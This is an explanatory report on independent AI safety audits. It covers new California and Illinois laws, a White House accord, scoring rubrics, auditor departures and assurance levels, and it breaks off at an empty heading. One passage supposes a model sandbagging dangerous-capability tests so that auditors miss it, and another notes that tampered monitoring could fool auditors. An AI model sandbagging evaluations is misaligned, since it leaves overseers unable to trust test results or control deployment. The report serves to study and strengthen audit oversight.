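# Comparability of independent AI safety audits under advisory scoring rubrics

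## What an AI safety audit is, and which laws and pledges call for one

In an AI safety audit, a party outside the company examines an AI developer's safety claims, controls or systems and states a conclusion. The developer is called the auditee. Until recently, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, which legislators call frontier models, mostly reported on themselves. Under the earlier rules in California, New York and the European Union, the developer assesses its own risks and then discloses what it found, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). During 2026, Illinois made yearly outside audits compulsory for the largest developers, California wrote rules for the people who perform such audits, and six American technology companies promised to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator.

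These measures cover who may audit in some detail but give very little guidance on how the auditor should turn findings into a verdict. In older fields, such as bank supervision, examiners usually do this with a rubric, which is a written set of criteria, grade descriptions and rules for combining grades. Some rubrics are binding, while others are advisory, meaning that the examiner must consider the rubric but may depart from it. Two auditors' conclusions are comparable if a reader can set them side by side and learn about the two developers rather than the auditors' habits.

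### Audits, evaluations and indexes

In a model evaluation, a tester gives a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and records how often it succeeds or how it behaves. In an audit, an auditor checks whether the developer has the controls it claims to have, whether its staff follow them, and whether the evidence supports its public statements. The auditor may run model evaluations or check the developer's own, but the scores are evidence, and somebody still has to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

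Lawmakers treat third-party evaluations and independent audits as separate duties. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists third-party evaluations among the topics that a developer's safety framework must cover, and lists the annual independent audit separately. According to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, a Massachusetts Senate bill would mandate independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. The Illinois auditor instead reports once a year on whether the developer complies with its obligations. This difference affects comparability because two laboratories can run an identical test on two models, but there is no such test for whether a company's managers would really stop a launch, so a conclusion about that depends more on the auditor's judgement.

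In a public safety index, an outside organisation grades a developer on public evidence, such as published policies, model documentation and news reports. The organisation needs no permission from the developer and usually sees no internal records. An auditor depends on the developer for access and sees material that the makers of an index do not. As a result, readers can seldom check the auditor's work, though they can examine the public evidence behind an index.

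California's legal terms do not match these definitions exactly. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. That is an audit in the sense above, though a narrow one. The act also creates the independent verification organization (IVO), an auditor whom the state designates for its expertise in assessing a model's risks and finding metrics for them. This work is closer to evaluation, and an IVO does not have to perform compliance audits to register.

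### Who pays, and what comes out

The audited company normally hires and pays the auditor. In Illinois, developers must retain an auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but forbids terms that tie the payment to the result.

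Rules like these address the incentive problem that arises when an auditor earns more for a favorable verdict. But if auditors use different methods, the rules do little to stop a developer who is free to choose among them from picking the method that suits it, even if it pays only an ordinary fee.

As for what an audit conclusion looks like, the nearest thing to a template is in California's other new act, AB 1405, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor's report must contain:

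- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis;
- for each deficiency, where appropriate, the measures that would reasonably address it;
- whether the auditee has implemented and followed its own internal safety standards, so far as they fall within the scope;
- the limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access;
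- a signed and dated statement that the audit met the act's requirements.

The list does not require a grade, a score or a pass mark. A reader might say a developer "passed" under AB 1405 if the report found no serious deficiencies, but the auditor decides what counts as serious. The item on limitations may be the most useful for comparison, since it requires the auditor to disclose where the examination was thin. But the report goes to the auditee, and the act does not require anyone to publish it. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois requires the developer to post a "high-level summary" of the audit on its website within 30 days. Outsiders will therefore mostly have to rely on summaries to compare developers.

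### California: SB 813 and the auditor's own method

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The act directs the state's Government Operations Agency to decide who may call itself an IVO, and to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. Under section 8898.1, each applicant submits the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies the IVO proposes using". The agency then considers the applicant's ability to assess risks, its staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. The act does not require the agency to write criteria for judging developers, so two IVOs with the same designation can score developers by different methods.

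The act uses the word "comparability" in clause (g) of the same section. The agency must align its procedures and criteria with existing audit and assurance standards, "to the extent practicable", "to promote consistency, comparability, and reliability across regulatory and industry frameworks". The practicability condition weakens this requirement, which also concerns only the fit between frameworks, for instance between California's criteria and those of a professional accounting body. The next clause supports this reading, because it lets a report prepared for one purpose serve for another so that companies need not duplicate work. Clause (g) does not address whether two IVOs would reach the same conclusion about the same developer.

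An earlier version of the bill would have brought audits much closer to a common standard. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a state commission that would have developed standards for AI auditors, including a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The advanced standard was to include criteria for the safety, efficacy, reliability, security and robustness of a system in operation. Neither standard is in the act that Newsom signed. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists amendments on August 13, 24 and 26, before both houses passed the bill on August 30.

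The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework". The case for flexibility is decent, since models change within months, nobody has yet shown which audit methods work best, and a weak standard in law could lock auditors into bad practice. The act also gives the agency some indirect influence over methods. The agency can reject applicants whose methods look poor, it must convene working groups on standards with safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must consider "failures to adhere to appropriate standards" among the grounds for suspending an IVO. But the act does not name those standards, and an agency that screens out the worst methods may still accept several respectable ones that give different results.

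SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in the state. One incentive to do so is that when someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. Each IVO must also send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report summarizing its standards and methodologies, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. Readers could use these reports to compare methods, except for anything the IVO redacts as a trade secret or for security reasons.

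### California: AB 1405 and the registry

AB 1405, which became law on the same day, applies to anyone who sells covered AI audits in California, whether or not the state has designated them as an IVO. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering. The act's detailed independence rules bar an auditor from evaluating its own work. An individual may not seek a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit, and the firm may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the auditee in the previous 12 months.

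AB 1405 requires registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards appropriate to the system or model being audited", but only to the extent that appropriate standards are available. The strength of this requirement depends on how many such standards exist and who decides whether one is appropriate. The auditor decides first. Each registrant files a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies and describes the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols. This procedure would be a natural place to report how often two of the firm's own teams agree, but the act requires only the basis for claims the auditor chooses to make. Accountants who meet certain conditions can satisfy the independence and reporting provisions through their existing professional rules, so two groups of registered auditors will work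 under somewhat different codes.

Two provisions could later make audits easier to compare. The auditor must keep the documentation behind its results for at least ten years, so a second party could in principle review the same evidence. The agency may also adopt regulations to carry out the act, and further professional standards on matters such as competence and objectivity. These might include a common rubric, though the act does not require the agency to adopt one.

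Newsom has tried to speed up implementation of both acts. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, directs the agency to finish and publish the IVO requirements and criteria by 1 May 2027, ahead of SB 813's deadline of 1 January 2028. It also moves the auditor registry forward from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The order does not mention the ban on unregistered audits, which keeps its statutory date, so California may have a working registry for about thirteen months before auditors have to register.

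The same order called for advice on requiring developers to have their safety frameworks and risk assessments independently verified, under standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". Even this stricter proposal would let the auditor choose the standard.

*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that the administration released an 85-page report with recommendations in November 2026, and that by early December McNerney had proposed a bill to set safety standards and require safety evaluations. Newsom was planning another executive order for the following week. The new deadlines fall in the term of his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, who has said he wants "robust standards" and independent verification in law. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026) in September, expects 2027 to be "the year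 of the AI audit".

### Illinois: a compulsory audit

Of the three states, only Illinois has made the audit itself a legal duty. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden says the audits cover the developer's compliance with the act and assess its internal controls for compliance. Crowell & Moring describes them more broadly, as an examination of "model risks and mitigations", which would involve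 a rather different amount of work.

The auditor must proceed in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, this phrase refers to rules for how auditors plan their work, how much evidence they gather and how they report. The criteria for judging the accounts themselves come from a separate body of accounting principles. Neither law firm mentions an equivalent of those principles for AI safety. An auditor can follow every rule about evidence and still have to decide alone how good a developer's safeguards need to be.

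Developers write part of the standard they are audited against. The act requires each large developer to write, publish and implement a "frontier AI framework", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". When an auditor checks whether a developer has implemented its framework, a developer with a cautious and detailed framework has more ways to fall short than one with a vague framework, and could look worse in an honest audit.

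The AI safety auditing profession hardly exists yet. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, there is roughly a year and a half between the bill's passage and the first audits to build the expertise and infrastructure the law will require.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary. The companies commit to four layers of control: technical and operational controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives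 the reports and makes sure the company fixes any reported problems.

The outside party is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This presumably means as the company intended, so, as with the Illinois frameworks, a modest control meets the test if it works as intended. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company use either kind of specialist. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing methodology. The signatories say they will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, and if they do, the rubric will have been written by the companies under audit.

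### What the four instruments leave open

| Instrument | Is the audit required? | Does it give a rubric? | What binds the auditor's method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | No; each applicant proposes its own metrics and methods | Unnamed "appropriate standards", as a possible ground for suspension |
| California AB 1405 | No; it regulates those who audit | No | Recognised industry standards, where appropriate ones are available |
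| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large developers | None in the law firms' accounts | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which govern how the auditor works |
| White House Accord | Promised, with no legal force | No | Nothing yet; the companies plan to agree on standards |

Suppose that in 2028 two large developers each publish a summary of their Illinois audit on their websites, and neither summary mentions a serious deficiency. One auditor may have spent weeks trying to break through the developer's safeguards, while the other may have read the policies and interviewed the staff. One may have changed the weights in a published rubric because the developer's case seemed unusual, while the other may have written a rubric from scratch. Both auditors could be competent and independent and have followed the law, and the two summaries would look much the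 same. If each auditor picks its own rubric or adapts one that others use, how does a pass from one compare with a pass from another?

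## What makes a scoring rubric advisory, and what counts as a departure

Two auditors who start from the same rubric and the same evidence can still disagree. They may interpret the rubric differently, or one of them may have deliberately set part of it aside. To tell which happened, a reader needs to know what the rubric contained and how much freedom the auditor had to depart from it.

### The parts of a rubric

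A full rubric has six parts. A criterion is a quality the auditor must judge, such as how well a developer protects its models from theft. An evidence requirement specifies what the auditor must examine before grading. Grade descriptions state what earns each grade, and a weight sets how much each criterion counts. A composite rule combines the grades into a composite rating, and a pass threshold is the lowest rating that passes. Many rubrics lack one or more of these parts, and an auditor who needs a missing part has to devise it.

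*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, September 2024) is an early example for AI safety. It proposed seven criteria for grading AI developers' safety frameworks, which only four companies had published at the time. Two of the criteria, credibility and robustness, concern whether the framework would work if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it, and transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can check. The criteria are supported by 21 indicators, which are questions to help the grader. For robustness, for instance, graders ask whether the framework has safety margins and whether the company stress-tests it.

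Each criterion gets a grade from A to F based on how fully the framework meets it, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort matches the stakes. A framework earns a C if it satisfies the core of the criterion, has "notable" areas for improvement and shows effort just short of what the stakes call for. It earns a D if it partially satisfies the criterion, has "major" areas for improvement and shows effort that falls short. One grader may call a gap notable that another calls major, and Alaga and colleagues warn that graders may struggle to separate the middle grades. The descriptions also don't cover a framework that has only minor gaps but shows poor effort.

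The rubric has no weights, and its creators advise against a single overall grade. In their example, a framework with an F on credibility and robustness and an A on everything else would have a respectable average but deserve no praise. They accept that readers may average the grades anyway, and in a footnote they sketch a formula that multiplies three category scores together, each with its own weight. With this formula, a very low score in any category would pull down the overall score sharply. But the weights would not affect the ranking, because doubling one of them doubles every developer's overall score.

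Alaga and colleagues suggested that experts could apply the rubric through surveys or through Delphi studies, in which they grade, discuss their reasons and grade again. They also suggested audits, in which the rubric "would serve as the audit standard" and the auditors would see confidential material and perhaps interview staff. If two auditors each wanted to report an overall grade, each would have to invent a rule for combining the rubric's separate grades.

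Later rubrics filled in some of the missing parts. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), mostly from SaferAI, which rates AI developers' risk management, noted that Alaga and colleagues had proposed criteria without applying them. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria of their own, each with a checklist. They took the criteria from a risk management scheme modelled on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so their rubric shares the earlier one's purpose more than its wording. They counted only the framework itself as evidence, whereas SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, had counted every public document. They made this change partly because companies that publish more would otherwise have an advantage.

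*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) offers a smaller rubric for judging how well a public document supports a safety claim. The grader scores each of eight categories from 0 to 4, combines the scores into a weighted total out of 100, and separately labels confidence in the underlying evidence. Published safety indices have their own scoring schemes.

| Part | Alaga and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Samadi |
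|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 7, with 21 indicators | 65, each with a checklist | 8 |
| Evidence | Depends on the method; auditors see confidential material | The company's framework only | Public documents only |
| Grades | A to F | Seven levels from 0% to 100% | 0 to 4 |
| Weights | None | Yes | Yes, from 10 to 18 out of 100 |
| Composite rule | None; a footnote sketches one | Weighted average | Weighted total, plus a confidence label |
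| Pass threshold | None | None | None |

None of the three has a pass threshold. If an auditor used one of them for a compulsory audit and announced that the developer had passed, the auditor alone would have set the threshold, which is the most consequential part of the rubric.

### Four strengths

What makes a rubric advisory is what the auditor owes when not following it. The amount of detail is a separate matter. This report distinguishes four strengths:

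- **Binding.** The auditor must follow the rubric wherever it applies, and any departure is a breach.
- **Presumptive.** The auditor must follow the rubric unless a stated test is met, and has to show that it is met.
- **Comply or explain.** The auditor may depart for any reason but must state the reason.
- **For information only.** The auditor must consider the rubric and may then set it aside without giving reasons.

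A rubric of any strength short of binding is advisory.

American financial auditors have worked with similar distinctions since 2004, when the Securities and Exchange Commission approved *Rule 3101* of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the body that sets standards for auditors of listed companies. The rule defines the verbs used in those standards. "Must" marks a duty without exceptions. "Should" marks a presumptive duty, meaning the auditor has to comply or demonstrate that an alternative achieved the standard's objectives and document how. "May" marks something the auditor has to think about, using professional judgement to decide whether to act on it. "Should consider" makes it presumptively mandatory to consider an action, but not to take it.

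"Should" can carry a different strength in other frameworks. ForHumanity, an American charity that drafts audit criteria for AI systems, also sorts its requirements by verb. Under its *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, an organisation satisfies a "should" either by complying or by documenting that it accepted the risk and why it found the risk tolerable, an approach known as comply or explain. The duty falls on the auditee here and on the auditor in the PCAOB's rule, but the bigger difference is how a poor explanation is treated. An auditor whose alternative did not achieve the objective has broken the PCAOB's rule, while an organisation that gives a weak reason under comply or explain has still explained itself, and readers have to judge the reason. How much a presumptive rubric constrains auditors in practice also depends on how closely reviewers examine their reasons.

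Some parts of a rubric can be binding while others are advisory. A regulator could make the criteria binding and the weights advisory, for example, or fix the form of the report and let auditors choose the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that auditors follow a standardised process and report in a standardised structure, but choose their own methods, define metrics and criteria, and adjust the scope as issues emerge. Two such reports would have the same headings, but their grades might rest on different tests.

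### Five kinds of departure

A departure is a decision to score, weigh, omit or add something in a way the rubric does not provide for. It can take five forms:

- omitting a criterion, for example leaving out external scrutiny because the developer is new;
- adding a criterion, such as the treatment of employees who report safety problems;
- changing a weight;
- overriding the composite rating, which means working out the rating by the rule and then reporting a different one;
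- substituting another test or another kind of evidence for the one the rubric requires, such as staff interviews for system logs.

An auditor can override the composite rating only if the rubric has a rule for forming it. US bank examiners, for example, form the composite CAMELS rating by judgement rather than by averaging the components, so they do not depart from the system when they give one component extra weight.

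An auditor exercises judgement within the rubric when making a choice that the rubric leaves open, such as whether a safeguard is "adequate". Stelling and colleagues' scale gives 25% to a criterion that a company has "partially addressed" and 50% to one it has "moderately addressed", and they admit that the boundary is not always sharp. Two graders who land on different sides of it have both followed the rubric. The rubric does, however, require graders to score "we may consider" below "we will". A grader who deliberately gave the two phrases equal credit would be overriding the rubric on a single criterion, while one who did so by accident would have made a mistake.

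Departures from a rubric can affect comparability less than differences in grading do. Samadi scores a passage in OpenAI's safety framework about what the company will disclose at 61 out of 100. The category for safeguards and remaining risk has the highest weight, 18, and a grade of 2 out of 4. Suppose a second auditor keeps every grade but departs from the rubric by doubling that weight, because they think safeguards matter twice as much. After rescaling, the total falls to about 59. If a third auditor follows the rubric's weights but reads the passage a little more generously and gives safeguards a 3, the total rises to 65.5. A change of weight moves the total a lot only when the criterion's grade is far from the average of the others, so counting departures is a poor way to estimate how far apart two auditors' scores are.

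### Three cases that test the definitions

Suppose first that a developer refuses to let the auditor see its internal capability tests, so the auditor cannot grade the criterion that depends on them. If the auditor leaves the grade blank, says why and gives no composite rating, this is arguably not a departure, because the auditor has followed the rubric as far as the developer allowed. California's AB 1405 already requires the report to disclose such gaps in access. But if the auditor gives a composite rating anyway by dropping the criterion and rescaling the others, every remaining weight changes, which is a departure unless the rubric has a rule for missing evidence.

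Whether an ungraded category is dropped or scored zero affects the total. In Samadi's example, where capability evidence has a weight of 14 and a grade of 2, the rescaled total is 63 without that category and 54 with a zero in its place. If ungraded criteria are dropped, a developer that expects a bad grade would also benefit from refusing access. Samadi's own rules mostly prevent this. A grader may remove a category only if the document's stated scope excludes it, gives little or no credit for work that a company has not reported, and gives partial credit for redacted material if the company explains what it withheld and why. Those rules cover public documents, but an auditor could apply them to refused access. Brundage and colleagues suggest reporting access separately from the grade. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which show how far the auditor had to take the company's word. They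 put the best of current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

In the second case, a rubric names a particular test of whether a model can break into computer systems. By the time of the audit, every leading model passes it, so the auditor uses a newer, harder test, which is a substitution. Under a binding rubric, the auditor would have to run the old test even though it no longer distinguishes between developers. Under a presumptive one, the auditor would have to show that the new test serves the same objective, which should not be difficult here. Readers do lose some comparability because the two tests are scored on different scales, but an auditor could limit the loss by running both for one round.

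If the rubric had asked only for "a suitable test of cyber capability", the same choice would have been a judgement within the rubric, and there would have been no departure to record. But two auditors could still have picked different tests, and their scores would have been just as hard to compare.

The third case is a danger that the rubric does not mention. This is likely to be common, because the list of recognised dangers keeps growing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment, and autonomous replication and adaptation to their frameworks during 2025. An auditor using a rubric from 2024 might have found a serious manipulation problem and had nowhere to record it.

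Suppose this auditor thinks the developer deserves a lower overall grade. The auditor could add a criterion for manipulation, with its own grade and weight, or leave the criteria alone and override the composite rating. Under the rubric of Alaga and colleagues, credibility covers the company's choice of threat models, so the auditor could also lower the credibility grade for ignoring manipulation, without departing from the rubric. The auditor's concern is the same in each case, and the effect on the result may be too, but the definitions classify what the auditor did, regardless of the reason. The new criterion is the easiest for a second auditor to check, by removing it and recalculating the result. The lower credibility grade is the hardest to check, because anyone who reviews only departures will never see it.

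### Would a binding rubric produce uniform results?

Without common guidance, auditors improvise. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes them as "left to their own devices" and warns of inconsistent quality. An obvious remedy is to forbid departures from the rubric. The argument is that if every auditor had to use the same criteria, weights, tests and composite rule, results would differ only because developers differ.

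A binding rubric prevents departures, but auditors still use judgement when they apply it. How much they still disagree depends on how the rubric is worded.

Formal requirements can leave a lot open, as an example from DNA analysis shows. American forensic laboratories use software to estimate how likely it is that a suspect contributed to a mixed DNA sample, and each laboratory must validate the software before relying on it in casework. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for this validation. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these validations as audits and compares the standard with five published validation reports. It concludes that all five could count as compliant but fell short of the standard's purpose. One aim of the standard was to identify the kinds of sample for which the software should not be used. The laboratories set no such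 limits and avoided describing errors as failures, and the formal requirements allowed both. The paper traces the problem to undefined terms and to requirements built on verbs such as "address" and "consider", which a laboratory can satisfy with little or no testing.

This matters because federal courts have excluded DNA results that fell outside the range a laboratory had validated, and at least one court has counted compliance with the standard in the software's favour. However, the study by Jin and colleagues is limited as evidence about AI audits. The laboratories were examining their own use of the software, so they had a motive to choose the easy reading, and an outside auditor might not share that motive. The study also did not have two parties audit the same laboratory, so it shows how much room the wording left for different readings but not how often auditors would disagree.

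*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) comes closer to measuring that, on a small scale. Two assessors used one published rubric and the same frozen evidence to grade the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave identical grades in 60% of 30 instances and differed by more than one level in only one. The disagreements clustered where the evidence was a written description rather than something the assessors could inspect directly. For example, a project's documents might describe scanning for vulnerabilities while nothing in the system blocked code that had skipped the scan. One assessor could give credit for the intention while the other marked the control down for the missing enforcement. Banning departures from the rubric would not have settled any of these cases, but a better evidence requirement would probably have settled many. The study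 recommends tying such controls to more inspectable evidence.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law is binding, but Jin and colleagues cite earlier work by Wright and others which found that its wording gives companies substantial discretion over whether a tool falls under it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a commercial guide and a relatively weak source, reports that among 32 companies, the comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance and the city agency found one. Both applied the same law, but the agency may simply have looked less carefully, so these figures don't establish that vague wording caused the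 gap.

An advisory rubric with specific criteria can leave auditors less room to disagree than a binding rubric with vague ones. For example, a binding rubric for a developer's defences against misuse might require auditors to fail any developer whose safeguards are not "adequate". Auditors could comply with it fully and still disagree about almost everything. An advisory rubric might give a B only if an outside team has spent at least two weeks attacking the safeguards within the past six months and the developer has fixed every serious flaw the team found. Auditors may depart from this rubric but have to explain why in the report. They have much less to disagree about, and readers can see any departures and correct for them.

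The argument is partly right, because a binding rubric should still produce more uniform results than an advisory one with the same wording. If the wording is precise enough, the results might be very uniform. But auditors then have to run the outdated test and ignore the unlisted danger. Some may also respond to a rule they think is wrong by adjusting the grades they still control, and so depart from the rubric without disclosing it.

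### Yes-or-no questions

Another proposal is to get rid of grades. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), records a public comment arguing that AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no inquiry, since auditors may be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance. The NTIA did not adopt this position. It observed that without agreed standards an audit may have to weigh many factors, and that in either case auditors need to disclose their scope and method for readers to compare the results.

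The commenter cited in the footnote is ForHumanity, a charity whose own documents make the case more fully. Its *IAAIS Audit Manual v1.5* (2023) presents compliant-or-not criteria as a way to recreate for AI the trust that financial audits have built over more than fifty years. ForHumanity argues that ambiguous criteria push auditors to presume non-compliance to be safe. Its auditors certify an organisation as compliant or not, with no partial compliance, and remain liable for the report. The appeal to auditors is understandable, since a finding that "the developer ran this test before release" would be much easier to defend in court than a B grade for robustness.

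A yes-or-no question can still require a great deal of judgement. The NTIA's suggested audit questions include whether a system has mitigated risks "to a sufficient degree" and whether there are "adequate controls" for monitoring it. Answering these questions means grading on a two-level scale. To reduce disagreement between auditors, questions need to be about things they can observe, but auditors cannot observe many of the most important facts about a developer. Narrow questions also encourage developers to satisfy only the wording. The NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) notes commenters' concern that audits can turn into rote checklist compliance.

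The main objection is that a yes-or-no result discards information that a grade would keep. The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored ranged from 8% to 34%. If they had set a pass mark of 50%, all twelve companies would have failed, and nobody could have told the best from the worst or seen whether any of them improved the following year. ForHumanity's scheme also loses information, because it counts both a developer that follows a "should" and one that documents why it did not as compliant, although they have responded to the risk quite differently.

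The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because detail is lost mostly in the single verdict at the end. An auditor could answer forty narrow questions with yes or no, publish all the answers and derive a grade from them. That would keep much of the detail and most of the advantage in court. The auditor would still face the hard decision if the law also requires a pass or a fail. A reader of both reports can see that two auditors who differ by one level on a four-level scale are close. But if the pass threshold falls between those levels, one developer passes and the other fails on the same evidence.

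## What it means for two audits to be comparable, and how agreement is measured

Two audit conclusions are comparable if a difference between them reflects a difference between the auditees rather than the auditors. Suppose one auditor gives a developer a B for its defences against misuse, and another gives a rival developer a C. If the grades are comparable, the first developer did better on whatever the rubric measures. If they aren't, the second auditor may have been stricter, seen more internal records or examined a riskier product.

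The clearest test of whether two audits are comparable would be to have both auditors examine both developers. But a developer normally hires one auditor, so readers have to ask whether the two audits had the same set-up and how closely auditors tend to agree when they grade the same thing.

### What has to match

A mismatch in any of seven features can produce a difference in grades by itself:

- **Object.** This is what the auditor examined. Developers run many systems at once, including research models, custom versions for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can correctly find the flagship product well controlled and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.
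- **Scope.** This is the set of risks the auditor covered. Brundage and colleagues list deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An auditor who covers only misuse might not notice that thieves could copy the model and run it without its safeguards.
- **Date.** Developers often change the filters, instructions and tools around a model, so a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It also matters whether the auditor reported before or after the company fixed the problems.
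- **Access.** One auditor may have read internal logs and interviewed staff, while another used only the model and a few documents.
- **Rubric.** Two auditors may use different rubrics, or depart from the same one in different ways.
- **Threshold.** A score of 60 passes if the threshold is 55 and fails if it is 65.
- **Confidence.** This is how sure the auditor is of the conclusion, and which errors the auditor could not rule out.

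Readers can correct for some mismatches if the reports are detailed enough. They can set aside a criterion that only one auditor graded, or apply their own pass threshold to both sets of scores. A mismatch in access is much harder to correct, because nobody knows what the auditor with less access would have found with more.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues make the differences in confidence explicit.

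At AAL-1, or limited assurance, a small team examines one system. The auditors query several versions of the model, can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and see limited internal information. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They mostly accept the company's statements without checking them, so they would miss an undisclosed model or an ability that takes skill to elicit. A typical conclusion is that in three weeks the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

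At AAL-2, or moderate assurance, the auditors also look at how the company works. They see some of the system's internals, samples of training and testing logs, and decision records, and they interview staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. This lets them catch sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results. They still assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

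At AAL-3, or high assurance, the auditors have full access to all the company's models and may examine any system or decision. They follow major training runs and launches as they happen and account for the company's computing power, which makes a large secret training run hard to hide. Someone might still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

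AAL-4, or very high assurance, is for cases where the auditors must assume that the company will cheat if it can. It involves several independent teams, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and hardware that can prove what it has been running. It is modeled on arms control, and one suggested use is verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
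|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if investment began soon |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, if investment began soon |

As Brundage and colleagues note, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. So if one developer earns a B at AAL-1 and another earns a C at AAL-2, readers can tell from the levels that the second auditor looked harder and had more chance of finding faults, but not which developer is safer.

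Two audits at AAL-2 provide roughly comparable confidence, but their grades are comparable only if the auditors also used the same rubric and applied it in much the same way. The auditors may have used different criteria, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists. The auditors may also have sampled different parts of the two companies.

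### Agreement and accuracy

Two auditors can agree and both be wrong. Suppose a model deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous abilities (sandbagging). Two auditors who run the same standard tests may agree that the model is harmless only because those tests don't detect the sandbagging.

A rubric can also produce agreement on something unimportant. If it graded safety frameworks by their length, any two auditors would give the same grades, and a difference between two developers' grades would reflect a real difference between the developers. The audits would be comparable in the sense used here, even though they measured the wrong thing.

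To measure accuracy, researchers need an outcome to check the grades against. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), a study of corporate sustainability ratings, contrasts them with credit ratings. Creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability that a borrower will default, while good sustainability performance depends on values that differ and change. AI safety audits fall between the two. "This developer will not cause a catastrophe" is a clear enough prediction, but if catastrophes are rare, a year without one is weak evidence that it is true.

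If two auditors give one developer different grades on the same evidence, and there is a right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Low agreement therefore limits how accurate auditors can be on average, which is a good reason to measure agreement. But high agreement doesn't show that auditors are accurate, and departing from a rubric might even improve their accuracy while reducing agreement.

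### Agreement on yes-or-no findings

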